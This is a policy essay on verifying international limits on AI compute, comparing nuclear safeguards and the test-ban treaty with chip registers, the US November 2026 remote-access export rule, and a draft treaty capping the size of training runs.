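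A state usually accepts inspection because it wants the goods supplied on that condition. Members of the NPT may not supply nuclear material or specialised nuclear equipment to a state that the treaty doesn't recognise as a nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to the material involved. A state outside the treaty can therefore refuse inspection of its own nuclear programme, but it must accept inspection of what it imports from members.

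INFCIRC/66 safeguards extend to what the original imports produce, because a list of only those imports would soon miss most of what mattered. Suppose a state buys a reactor under safeguards and loads it with uranium from its own mines. Both the uranium and the plutonium that forms in it come under safeguards. If the state moves that plutonium to a reactor it built itself, safeguards still cover the plutonium and any new material produced from it. The agency lists the second reactor in a subsidiary part of its inventory for as long as the safeguarded plutonium is there. The original uranium can leave safeguards once the operator has removed it from the first reactor and separated out the plutonium, but the plutonium stays covered.

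A separate rule applies when safeguarded and unsafeguarded fuel are mixed. If safeguarded fuel supplies 20% of the fissionable isotopes in an otherwise unsafeguarded reactor, 20% of the plutonium produced is subject to safeguards. If it supplies 30% or more, all of the plutonium is. A state may also remove one batch of material from safeguards by placing another under them, provided the substitute is the same element and matches the original in quantity and quality.

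Safeguarded material may not leave a state's jurisdiction until the IAEA is satisfied that the material is returning to its original supplier, leaving under limited arrangements for purposes such as processing or research, or going to a state where it will be safeguarded. In the last case, the agency must have arranged to safeguard the material itself or, in some cases, have accepted comparable safeguards there. These rules are stricter than those in INFCIRC/153, under which a confirmation from the recipient can be enough. Inspectors can also examine a substantial shipment before it leaves.

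The duration of the duty was at first less certain, because safeguards could end when the agreement behind them expired. In 1973 the agency's Board tied the length of these agreements to the period in which a state actually uses the items (GOV/1621). According to the IAEA's 1989 study, the Board also wanted rights and obligations over supplied and produced nuclear material to continue until the agency ended safeguards on it. The agency can do so when, for instance, someone has used up the material or diluted it beyond any relevant use. A state therefore cannot end safeguards on plutonium simply by waiting for an agreement to expire.

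The Board also had to clarify what states had promised. The agreements prohibited use of an item "to further any military purpose", but in May 1974 India tested a nuclear device that it described as peaceful. The following February the agency's Director General told the Board that the promise ruled out nuclear explosives of any kind, and later agreements explicitly banned them. A compute treaty that banned only "military" training runs could be similarly ambiguous, since a civilian laboratory can train a model that an army later uses.

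### Obligated material and what makes a duty follow it

Nuclear suppliers often want a say in what happens to their material long after they sell it. They set conditions of sale in cooperation agreements with recipients, and officials call material under these conditions "obligated". Australia, for example, tracks its uranium exports as Australian obligated nuclear material and requires its consent before the recipient sends them to a third country, enriches them to 20% or more, or reprocesses them. The same material can carry obligations to more than one country if one mined it and another enriched it.

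These labels exist only in the accounts. Since nobody can tell Australian uranium atoms from Canadian ones after a plant has mixed them, the operator assigns each obligation to a share of the output. If a quarter of the uranium going in is Australian-obligated, a quarter of the product will be too. Chips are easier to track because each one remains identifiable.

Legally, someone has to accept the duty again at each step, because it does not travel with the uranium. INFCIRC/66 binds nobody until a safeguards agreement incorporating its rules enters into force. When a supplier consents to a transfer from one country to another, the new holder owes duties because it has its own agreement with the supplier or the IAEA. Under some early cooperation agreements, the supplier carried out the inspections. When the parties later wanted the IAEA to take over, they had to conclude a new agreement with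 the agency, typically signed by both supplier and recipient. If an exporter breaks the rules and ships to a country with no such agreement, the supplier can cut off the exporter, but the receiving country has broken no promise.

Chip sales would need a similar series of commitments. A manufacturer could require its buyer to report the chips' location and to impose the same requirement on the next buyer. But a contract generally binds only those who sign it. If one reseller leaves out the clause, a later buyer who acquired the chips in good faith may owe nothing. The United States does claim authority over the chip itself under its export law, but that is the law of only one state.

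A treaty could repair a broken series of contracts within its members' territory by having each government require anyone holding a listed chip to register it, whatever their contract said. That duty would depend on the law of the place where the chip was, so an obligation attached to the chip needs territorial jurisdiction to enforce it. The main gain over a purely territorial scheme is that the holder would be barred from sending a chip away until someone at the destination had accepted the duty.

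Leasing would avoid some of this, as the 1946 consultants saw. If the manufacturer or an international body kept ownership, it could write inspection rights into every lease and recall the chips from any customer that refused inspection. It might still need a local court to get them back.

### Why nuclear inspectors began to look at whole states

Item-specific safeguards can work as intended and still miss a country's most important facilities. According to the IAEA's study of the Middle East, in 1989 the agency safeguarded a 5-megawatt research reactor in Israel and some heavy water from the United States, but not Israel's 26-megawatt reactor in the Negev desert. Inspectors could verify that Israel had not misused the smaller reactor, but they had no right to inspect the larger one.

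The NPT called for comprehensive safeguards, which have broader coverage than item-specific ones. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) explains how the broader coverage changes inspection planning. Inspectors working under a comprehensive agreement consider every technically plausible way the state could acquire weapons material, including through secret plants, whereas under an item-specific agreement they consider only how the state could divert or misuse the listed items.

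By the end of 2024, India, Israel and Pakistan were the only states where the IAEA still applied item-specific safeguards. According to IAEA figures, 191 states had safeguards agreements of some kind by June 2025. The three states are good evidence that a state will accept inspection of particular imports while refusing it elsewhere. They also show the risk of inspecting only particular items, because India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons and Israel is widely believed to have them.

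Any register of chips would share this limitation. It could show that 2,000 listed chips were where they should be, but not that a country had no others. A treaty meant to prove that nobody was secretly training large models would therefore need inspectors who could search for unlisted chips.

Item-based duties may still be useful for compute, despite the nuclear history. Many countries have uranium deposits, so a state can start its own supply without importing any. But very few factories make the most advanced chips, and a register that began there would include almost everything they produced from then on. The IAEA and its members also kept some of the older item-specific agreements in reserve. When a comprehensive agreement takes effect, a protocol can suspend the older one for as long as the broader safeguards apply. A compute treaty could do the same, so that a state that left the comprehensive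 scheme would still owe duties on the chips it had imported.

### A register from the factory to the scrapyard

A chip register would need rules for a chip's whole life, starting when the finished chip left the factory. The chip's entry would then record its serial number, model, performance in TPP and first holder. The factory could otherwise sell some chips without registering them, so inspectors would compare the number registered with the number it should have produced, given the silicon wafers it had used and the share of chips that normally fail testing. Printed serial numbers are easy to copy, so the manufacturer would also store a secret cryptographic key in each chip, which the chip could use to prove its identity electronically.

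The register would have to leave out ordinary consumer hardware to stay manageable. INFCIRC/66 exempts small amounts of material, such as one kilogram of plutonium, but the limit applies to the state's total. A limit for each buyer would be a mistake, because someone could build a large cluster from many small exempt purchases.

Companies had bought millions of AI chips before any register existed. Members could require owners to register these by a certain date, and manufacturers could refuse to repair unregistered ones, but some owners would still not register. If the world's computing capacity doubled every year, the unregistered chips could make up at most an eighth of it after three years. But their number would fall only as they broke down or became too expensive to run, and a developer looking for 10,000 old H100s might still find them. Commercial owners replace chips within a few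 years, which helps, but a secret government programme might care less about the electricity bill and keep its old chips running for longer.

**Chips made by non-members.** A non-member that makes its own chips need not register any of them. Two rules from INFCIRC/66 could partly address this. Its mixing rule could be applied to clusters, allowing inspectors to examine an entire cluster if registered chips supplied 30% or more of its performance. Its rule on produced material could be applied to factories, so that chips made with imported lithography machines, which print the circuits, would have to be registered. Both would need the importing state's agreement. Neither rule would cover a country that had its own chips and its own machines. The mixing rule would also encourage evaders to keep registered and unregistered chips in separate clusters.

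**Transfers.** The seller and buyer would each report a sale or move so inspectors could compare the reports. The seller could not deliver the chips until the buyer had accepted the duty and the destination state had agreed to admit inspectors. Rentals are harder to cover because the chips stay in place and the holder does not change. The treaty could treat the rental of a large cluster as a transfer that the holder must report.

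**Inspection.** Inspectors could ask to see a random sample of a holder's registered chips instead of all of them. If a fraction *f* of the chips is missing, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one missing chip is about 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Suppose a company has registered 10,000 chips and secretly sold 500. A sample of 59 would include a missing chip about 95% of the time. If the company had sold only 100, the chance would be about 45%.

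Spreading the theft across companies would not help an evader much. To get 1,000 chips, an evader could take ten from each of 100 companies that hold 1,000 apiece, but inspectors who sampled 59 chips at every company would expect to find chips missing at about 45 companies. These figures assume that inspectors choose the serial numbers, that nobody can fake a chip's identity, and that inspectors can tell a stolen chip from a broken one.

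**Loss and scrapping.** The last assumption is the weakest, because chips fail in normal use and a holder could sell a working one and report it as scrap. INFCIRC/66 requires a state to report without delay when it has good reason to believe that losses exceed what the agency accepts as normal for the facility. The operator of a chip register could similarly set a normal failure rate and investigate companies that exceeded it. The operator would also keep each entry open until the manufacturer had taken the chip back or an inspector had seen its remains. Manufacturers would need to destroy returned chips or register them again after repair.

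**The end of the duty.** Following GOV/1621, the duty would last as long as the chip was useful, rather than until a fixed date. The treaty could release whole chip models from the duty once they had become too slow to matter. Thousands of slow chips can still do a lot together, so it would be safer to check how many of a model remained in use before releasing it.

Yonadav Shavit proposed an early version of this approach in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). He suggested monitoring the chip supply chain and checking what the chips were doing. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training, and the developer would later have to show how it had produced that model. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips to make sure the records were complete. The supply-chain monitoring was meant to stop anyone from building up a large stock of chips outside the system.

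Later proposals rely less on the chip. Baker and colleagues still proposed checking samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, but added whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence in case the chip records failed. The UN Scientific Advisory Board described power meters and network monitors for existing machines, which do not depend on new chip features. Both changes seem sensible, given how widely experts disagree about when secure verification hardware could be ready. A simple register of chip holders and locations could begin sooner, though it would not show what anyone had trained.

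### The Singapore company's 1,000 chips

A register would list the Singapore company as the holder of all 1,000 H100s. An inspectorate could add up the chips' performance and see that the total exceeded the US threshold, without asking Malaysia and Indonesia to compare declarations. Moving some of the chips to a third country would not lower the total. But if the company registered each half under a different subsidiary, the register would show two holders with 500 chips each, and inspectors would have to find out that the subsidiaries shared an owner. The Chinese developer would not appear unless the treaty required the company to report large rentals.

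If the company then wanted to move its 500 Malaysian chips to a country outside the treaty, it could not lawfully ship them until that country agreed to let inspectors see them. Its government might well agree, since it would be opening one room in one data centre and could keep the rest of its AI sector closed. If it refused, Malaysia would have to stop the shipment.

If the company shipped the chips anyway and described them as ordinary servers, inspectors would find them missing at the next inspection in Malaysia. Malaysia could fine the company, and manufacturers could refuse to repair the chips or sell the company more. But the country that received the chips would not have accepted any obligation, so inspectors would still need its permission to enter the building where they were kept.

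## The case for control by the supplier state

A chip register stops working once chips reach a country that has made no commitments under the inspection regime. A state that controls the supply of chips can still influence whoever holds them there, because the holder will want to buy more. A data centre company that cannot buy Nvidia's next model will lose customers to one that can, so the threat of being cut off works even if inspectors never visit its buildings.

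The main advantage of supplier control is that one government can start it alone. Nuclear safeguards spread over decades as states signed agreements one by one, but the US rule of November 2026 on rented computing power applied to data centres around the world from the day it was published. The US government could attempt this because Nvidia is a US company and TSMC relies on US technology. A buyer who rejects the US conditions has few other suppliers to choose from.

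Nuclear suppliers used this kind of leverage to get IAEA inspectors into buildings in states outside the NPT. But US chip controls do not involve an international agency. Chip sellers and data centre companies have to investigate their customers, and US officials can ask for the results.

### How US law stays with a chip

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations cover all goods of US origin and everything exported from the United States, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*. They also cover foreign products whose US content exceeds a set share, generally 25%, or 10% for sanctioned destinations. The most important provisions for AI chips are the "foreign direct product" rules, which cover certain goods made abroad with US technology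 or production equipment, even if the goods contain no US parts.

TSMC can make an H100 in Taiwan and ship it straight to Malaysia without the chip ever entering the United States, but US law still applies to it as the direct product of US technology. BIS kept the worldwide version of this rule for advanced chips when it revised its controls in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The chip remains subject to US law even inside a foreign-made server, as The National Law Review notes.

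Once a chip is subject to the regulations, its first export may need a licence, and so may any later re-export or in-country transfer, even if no American is involved. A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another, as would happen if the Singapore company in the hypothetical case shipped its Malaysian servers to Indonesia. An in-country transfer is a change in the item's user or use within one foreign country, as would happen if the company sold those servers to a Malaysian firm.

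US law imposes the same duty on every new holder. This addresses a weakness of the chip register, in which a duty could lapse if one reseller left a clause out of a contract. But the new holder's own government may not accept the duty, because having supplied the technology is not among the four usual grounds on which a state can make rules.

European governments rejected a similar claim in 1982, when the Reagan administration extended US export controls to European companies using US technology to build equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that this violated international law, France ordered a US-owned company to deliver its compressors anyway, and Washington lifted the controls within months. The episode suggests that supplier control is weakest against close allies determined to go ahead, particularly when they already have the technology.

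### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to apply supplier control to every country. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, although a customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without one, which the White House put at roughly 1,700 advanced chips. The rule sorted countries into tiers, with 18 in the most favoured, and limited the chips that some approved companies could place in other countries, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. It also controlled exports of certain models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

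Licence applications under this system would have given Washington a record of most large foreign clusters built from new chips. But companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and US allies had protested against it, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS rescinded most of it in November 2026. A supplier state can therefore quickly impose a worldwide system that its next government can drop just as quickly.

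### The rule of November 2026

The replacement has a narrower aim, which BIS (2026) presented as stopping companies from avoiding existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on 19 November 2026 before the public had commented. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

The central provision, section 744.24, requires a licence from anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips, or servers containing them, knowing that they are going to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The data centre can be in any foreign country. The rule covers access by companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of the 22 countries under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026)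 lists these 22 countries, which include China, Russia, Iran, Cambodia and Nicaragua.

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives roughly 15,800 TPP. The National Law Review uses the more exact figure of 15,832, so it takes 758 H100s to exceed the trigger, or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Five of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks are enough, and a large data centre contains many more.

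The 12 million threshold applies only to computing power that the restricted companies can use. A site with 100,000 H100s does not trigger section 744.24 if it has no such customers, but renting 758 to a Chinese company is enough to trigger it. BIS also adds up the access provided across "linked data centers", which need only a digital link that lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

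This is the kind of cross-border total that a purely territorial treaty would struggle to calculate. But section 744.24 requires the sites to be linked. A Chinese developer could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators without triggering it. If the developer then used its own software to exchange training updates among the sites, lawyers could argue about whether they had become "linked", and the operators might not know about one another.

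**Headquarters and ownership.** A Chinese developer cannot avoid the rule by renting through a Singapore subsidiary, because the test applies to the ultimate parent. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS says the word "for" in the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. A data centre would therefore need to identify its tenant's clients as well as the tenant. Sellers must also check whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer, a requirement BIS added to catch restructurings and spin-offs.

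The licence requirement depends on what the seller knows, and US export law counts awareness of a high probability of a prohibited use as knowledge. BIS expects a seller to obtain information about the data centre's customer checks and to be able to produce it. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS will presume that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. This gives the seller a strong reason to demand answers, but those answers come from the data centre, which may have been deceived by its tenant or may have its own reasons to lie.

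A data centre might buy its chips for local customers and rent them to a Chinese company a year later. BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer, so whoever holds the chips needs a licence even if they had no part in importing them. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that sellers must warn recipients about this when they supply chips without a licence. US law therefore covers a change of use even when the chips stay in the same racks under the same owner, which nuclear-style transfer rules would miss.

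A data centre that was already giving restricted companies this much access when the rule appeared has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions". This sanction illustrates supplier control, since the United States can refuse to let the company have more chips even though it cannot remove those already in the building.

According to WilmerHale, BIS waives the licence requirement for access used only for a "commercial recommender system", as long as the exporter files a report. Such a system ranks, filters or suggests products or content, as an online shop does, and may not generate new content. The exclusion spares a large and fairly harmless use of AI chips. But BIS cannot tell from a sales record whether the chips are used only for recommender systems, because the same chips could train a language model.

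The rule also requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a heightened risk that buyers will pass chips on. This requirement applies whatever the chips are for and whoever rents them. When reviewing applications, BIS considers how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government coordinates with BIS on enforcement. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports listing the parties, destination, product, quantity and TPP. Holland & Knight also report a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities.

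### The Singapore company under the US rule

In the hypothetical case, the Singapore company's two linked sites together give its Chinese tenant 1,000 × 15,832 = 15,832,000 TPP, so it needs a licence.

Disconnecting the sites would bring each one below the trigger, but the chips might still need a licence under an older control. Since October 2023, US rules have required a licence to send advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now maintains that this always included chips for a data centre where such an entity is the main remote user, with more than 50% of the computing power. That test has no minimum size. The table applies both tests to H100s shipped for the Chinese developer's use.

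| Chips the developer rents | TPP | More than 12,000,000? | More than half of the data centre? |
|---|---:|---|---|
| All 500 at an unlinked site | 7,916,000 | No | Yes |
| All 1,000 at two linked sites | 15,832,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 757 at a site with 10,000 | 11,984,824 | No | No |
| 758 at a site with 10,000 | 12,000,656 | Yes | No |

The company could therefore lose its tenant's business even if it separated the two sites. The developer would do better to move to a much larger data centre and rent 757 chips. The limit would slow but not prevent a training run of 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for stricter duties. At their theoretical peak, the 757 chips would take about 153 days to complete it, compared with 116 days for the original 1,000.

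The developer could also rent chips in the United States. The National Law Review points out that chips in a US data centre have not been exported, so a Chinese company that rented 10,000 of them in Texas would fall outside section 744.24. That limit may make sense for a government that can monitor and regulate its own data centres by other means, but it would leave a large gap in an international regime, and other governments would notice that the gap favoured the United States.

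### Whether BIS had the authority

The earlier advice that renting out computing power fell outside the export regulations dates from a 2009 advisory opinion. BIS reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

Many in Congress thought that changing this would take a new law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the executive branch authority over exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items, but it does not explicitly address remote access. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to that authority. Announcing a Senate version, the Office of Senator McCormick (2025) said that under current law BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreign actors train models by accessing advanced US chips. FDD Action (2026), a group campaigning for the bill, made the same claim in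 June 2026. The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it had not become law when BIS issued its rule.

BIS had supported the bill, which WilmerHale treats as a sign that the agency thought it lacked the power. This is fairly good evidence of what officials believed, but it does not settle what the 2018 Act means. Agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they think they may already have, and a bill's sponsors have a reason to describe existing law as inadequate.

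BIS's argument looks strongest for chip sales. The 2018 Act plainly covers exports, and regulators have long attached conditions on an item's final use. The argument is weaker for chips that were abroad before the rule and have not moved, because BIS must argue that a new customer changes the "use" of a machine that its owner bought to provide computing power to customers and that still does so. WilmerHale also notes that BIS has not identified which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift, or defined the "significant" computing power that existing providers need a licence to supply. BIS seems to mean the 12 million threshold.

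The reinterpretation of the 2023 control is the most contestable part. Companies had built data centres in South-East Asia partly on the understanding that they could rent to Chinese customers. BIS told exporters in 2026 that licence requirements applied worldwide to chips destined for companies with Chinese headquarters, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026), but a chip that a Malaysian company owns and rents to a Chinese company is a different case. BIS now advises companies that broke the rule under its new reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past deployments "significant but contestable".

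### Singapore, Malaysia and China

Singapore refuses to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, which makes direct enforcement difficult. A Singapore company that broke only section 744.24 might face no penalty at home, but it would still have to consider whether it could stay in business without US chips.

Malaysia has moved closer to Washington while acting under its own law. In November 2026 its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. The timing suggests that US pressure played a part, although Malaysia also has its own reasons to track data centres' electricity use. If the government carries out the plan, it will have information that a territorial inspectorate would need and that US export law alone could not compel it to collect.

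China's government has long condemned US chip controls as an abuse of export law. In May 2025, BIS warned companies anywhere in the world that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked violating US rules. China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped carry out the US measures could be breaking Chinese law. A data centre that serves Chinese customers may therefore face penalties from one government for obeying the other.

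The Megaspeed case shows that a supplier state can act quickly but can establish little by doing so. The United States barred the company, which denies wrongdoing, from buying more chips while US officials were still investigating allegations that it had passed restricted ones to Chinese customers. Washington did not have to prove the allegations to an international body or wait for Singapore and Malaysia to finish their own investigations. This speed is useful if the allegations are true, but if they are false, the company has been punished on suspicion. In either case, the ban does not reveal where the existing chips are or what they have computed.

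### Getting a US officer through the door

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) inspects some goods abroad. Its officers work from US embassies, and other officials travel from the United States to help them. In an end-use check, they visit a foreign company before or after a shipment to see whether the company is a genuine business and whether the goods are where the buyer said they would be. In the early 2020s, BIS carried out on the order of a thousand checks a year across all the goods it controls.

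These officers can enter only with the host government's consent, as the *Lotus* judgment requires. In China, they have to arrange visits through the commerce ministry under a 2004 understanding. For a long time, a government could obstruct a check with little consequence for the company being checked.

Under a policy BIS announced in October 2022, it may put a company on its Unverified List if the host government prevents a check for 60 days. This makes it harder for suppliers to sell to the company. After another 60 days BIS may move the company to the Entity List, which means that suppliers need a licence to sell it US goods and will often not get one. Two months after the announcement, BIS took a group of Chinese companies off the Unverified List because the ministry had allowed checks to go ahead, and moved several Russian companies to the Entity List because the Russian government had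 not allowed them.

China's consent is the best evidence that a threat to supply can obtain access, even from a rival. China still needed US goods when it agreed, whereas Russia was already under sweeping sanctions and had little more US supply to lose. The checks were modest. An officer can confirm that servers are in a room but is unlikely to find out who has rented them over the past year, and a thousand visits a year would cover only a small share of the world's buyers of controlled goods.

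BIS could also make access a condition of sale. Its validated end-user programme lets approved foreign companies receive certain goods without a separate licence for each shipment if they agree to on-site reviews by US officials. In October 2024 it created a version for data centres. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* kept much of the existing framework but also required the host government to assure Washington that the technology would be "safe and secure", according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). This came close to a supplier-run inspection regime, because the company accepted visits and the host government gave an undertaking. BIS abolished the data centre version in November 2026, but the general programme remains.

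The Gulf agreements of 2025 gave Washington another chance to bargain for access. US rules already required licences to ship advanced chips to most of the Middle East. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips or their equivalent. It said both companies would have to meet security and reporting requirements, but did not mention visits by US officials. The licences could require such visits without the public knowing, so it remains uncertain whether the agreements made them a condition of supply.

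Later rules rely mainly on buyers to do the checking. A January 2026 rule on licences for chip sales to China requires the recipient to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. Section 744.24 similarly relies on sellers and data centres to check their customers. Neither rule gives BIS an independent way to find a chip that someone has moved. The proposed Chip Security Act is meant to address this gap.

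### Rules without a vote

The states most affected by US chip controls have no formal say in them. Foreign governments and companies can send comments on the November 2026 rule, but BIS does not have to follow them. BIS can add countries to the list of five, and the Commerce Department has said it might respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations if a state tolerates evasion. The controls can also affect companies in friendly countries. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify as "authorized" under another part of the rule, so those without separate approval face immediate disruption when they have advanced chips made abroad.

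The obligations are also one-sided. The United States does not open its own data centres to Malaysian inspectors in exchange for information about Malaysia's, and section 744.24 places no limit on what a US developer may train. The section was designed to keep computing power from particular countries, so it should not be judged as a treaty. But a government worried about dangerous AI development in general would learn nothing from it about the largest US training runs, and China could hardly accept it as verification of a mutual limit.

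Such one-sided rules work only while buyers lack a good alternative. BIS has tried to protect its position by restricting the foreign factories that make chips for Chinese designers and by discouraging the use of Huawei's chips, but it cannot stop China from making chips at home with its own equipment. If those chips become good enough and China exports them, a Malaysian data centre will be able to refuse US conditions and still buy hardware. The chips don't have to match Nvidia's, since a buyer may accept slower ones in exchange for fewer questions about its customers.

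While a supplier state still has leverage, it could use it to start a treaty. Washington could exempt a country from export licensing if its government admitted international inspectors to every large cluster, much as nuclear suppliers made IAEA safeguards a condition of sale. The host government's consent would give inspectors a right of entry that US law cannot grant. Host governments would probably ask for the same inspections in the United States, and Washington would have to decide whether to accept them in return for access to data centres in countries such as Malaysia.

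## The case for regulating the training run or the use, wherever it happens

Because the US rule of November 2026 regulates exports, it does not cover chips in Texas or limit what American developers may train. Governments could instead agree that nobody may start a training run above a certain size without permission. That rule would apply in both Texas and Malaysia, to both rented and owned chips, and to runs that developers move or split between countries.

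The case for this approach is that the danger comes from what the chips compute. The same H100 can forecast the weather, recommend films or help train a model that could break into a power grid's control system. Restrictions on chips burden all three users, whereas a limit on training should mainly burden the third. It would also bind American and Chinese developers equally, which makes it a more plausible basis for a treaty than one country's export law. It would still apply if a state began making its own chips, because operations count toward the limit whether they run on a Huawei or an Nvidia processor.

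A rule could also cover the use of a finished model, as the US exemption for commercial recommender systems does in a small way. Most treaty proposals focus on training because a large run has a beginning and an end, and governments can stop it before the model exists. Writing such a rule is much easier than detecting violations.

### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, prohibits an event. Each party promises not to carry out any nuclear explosion and to prevent such explosions anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. The treaty does not limit how many warheads or weapons laboratories a party may have.

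Its inspection rules cover a similarly broad range of places. Under the treaty text published by Justice Canada, a party may request an inspection on another party's territory, at any other place under a party's jurisdiction or control, or "in any area beyond the jurisdiction or control of any State". This last category includes the high seas, where inspectors would have no host government to ask. Defining the violation by activity extends the mandate to places that belong to no state, but inspecting the territory of a state that has not joined the treaty still requires that state's consent.

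An inspection under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty may cover up to 1,000 square kilometres, according to *On-site inspection*, a guide by the CTBTO, the organisation preparing to enforce the treaty. The area has to be large because monitoring data may locate an explosion only roughly. An inspection needs the votes of at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council, which must decide within 96 hours of the request. The state concerned may join the discussion, but it cannot vote or refuse an approved inspection. Inspectors must arrive within six days of the request and may stay for 60 days, or 130 with an extension.

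Inspectors under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty have one task, which is to establish whether a nuclear explosion took place and, if possible, who was responsible. The treaty text published by the CTBTO allows the inspected state to protect unrelated secrets but forbids it to use that right to conceal a violation. A compute treaty could limit inspections in the same way. Inspectors would ask whether a prohibited training run had taken place, and the operator could shield the data of uninvolved customers.

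The test-ban treaty is not in force, so inspectors have practised these procedures only in exercises. By August 2026, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it (Gungor, 2026, *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban*). But 44 named states must all ratify it before it takes effect, and nine have not, including the United States, China and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023 (The Korea Times, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). The treaty is therefore good evidence that most states will accept inspection of a prohibited activity, but not that the leading military powers will. A compute treaty with the same entry rule would give every named state a veto.

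Nuclear explosions are also easier to detect from a distance than training runs. An explosion sends waves through rock, water and air and may release radioactive particles, which the treaty's monitoring stations can detect from far away. Inspectors therefore do not have to visit any site until there are signs of an explosion. A training run uses electricity and gives off heat, but so does a data centre that answers users' questions. An activity-based compute treaty would therefore probably need inspectors or their instruments inside data centres before anyone had broken the rule.

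### A draft treaty on training runs

The most detailed attempt to write such a treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out fifteen articles meant to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will to adopt the agreement, and describe many of its numbers as best guesses. Its articles are still useful for working out what an activity-based mandate would require.

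The draft prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Several existing models exceed this limit, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold for stricter duties. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, a government would have to notify an international body in advance, give its staff access to the training code and data, and estimate the total number of operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would both have to approve the run in writing. Runs below 10²² would need no approval. The body could make exceptions for activities it considered safe, such as training medical systems or self-driving cars.

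The draft defines a violation by the size of the training run, but it bases inspections on where the chips are. Any cluster with more computing performance than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. A hospital that used 24 H100s to analyse scans would have to declare them, and perhaps move them to a larger data centre, even if it never trained a model. The draft therefore gives up part of the main attraction of an activity-based rule, which is that it doesn't burden people who aren't doing the regulated activity.

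Scher and colleagues chose the figure of 16 H100s partly by working backwards from the training limits. On fairly optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. A developer with one small unmonitored cluster could therefore carry out a run that it should have reported, but a prohibited run would be very slow.

Governments would have 120 days to find and declare their clusters. Inspectors could then use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check the declaration. If they could not verify what a site's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off. The international body could also require slower connections between chips. This would allow inference (running a finished model) but make large training runs impractical, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster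 connections than inference does.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would keep the registers, coordinate monitoring and propose changes to the rules. Its director could change the training limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the Council's approval. Other states could join the Council later, but until Malaysia and Singapore did, they would have to follow its rules without a vote on them.

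Under the draft's provision for challenge inspections, a government would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of the Council's decision, up to 20 times a year. But the decision requires consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections of their own sites. The test-ban treaty avoids this by requiring 30 votes and giving no state a veto. The draft compensates in part by letting both powers rely on their own intelligence services and see everything the technical body learns. But even with good satellite images of a suspected secret data centre, the United States might be unable to get inspectors inside.

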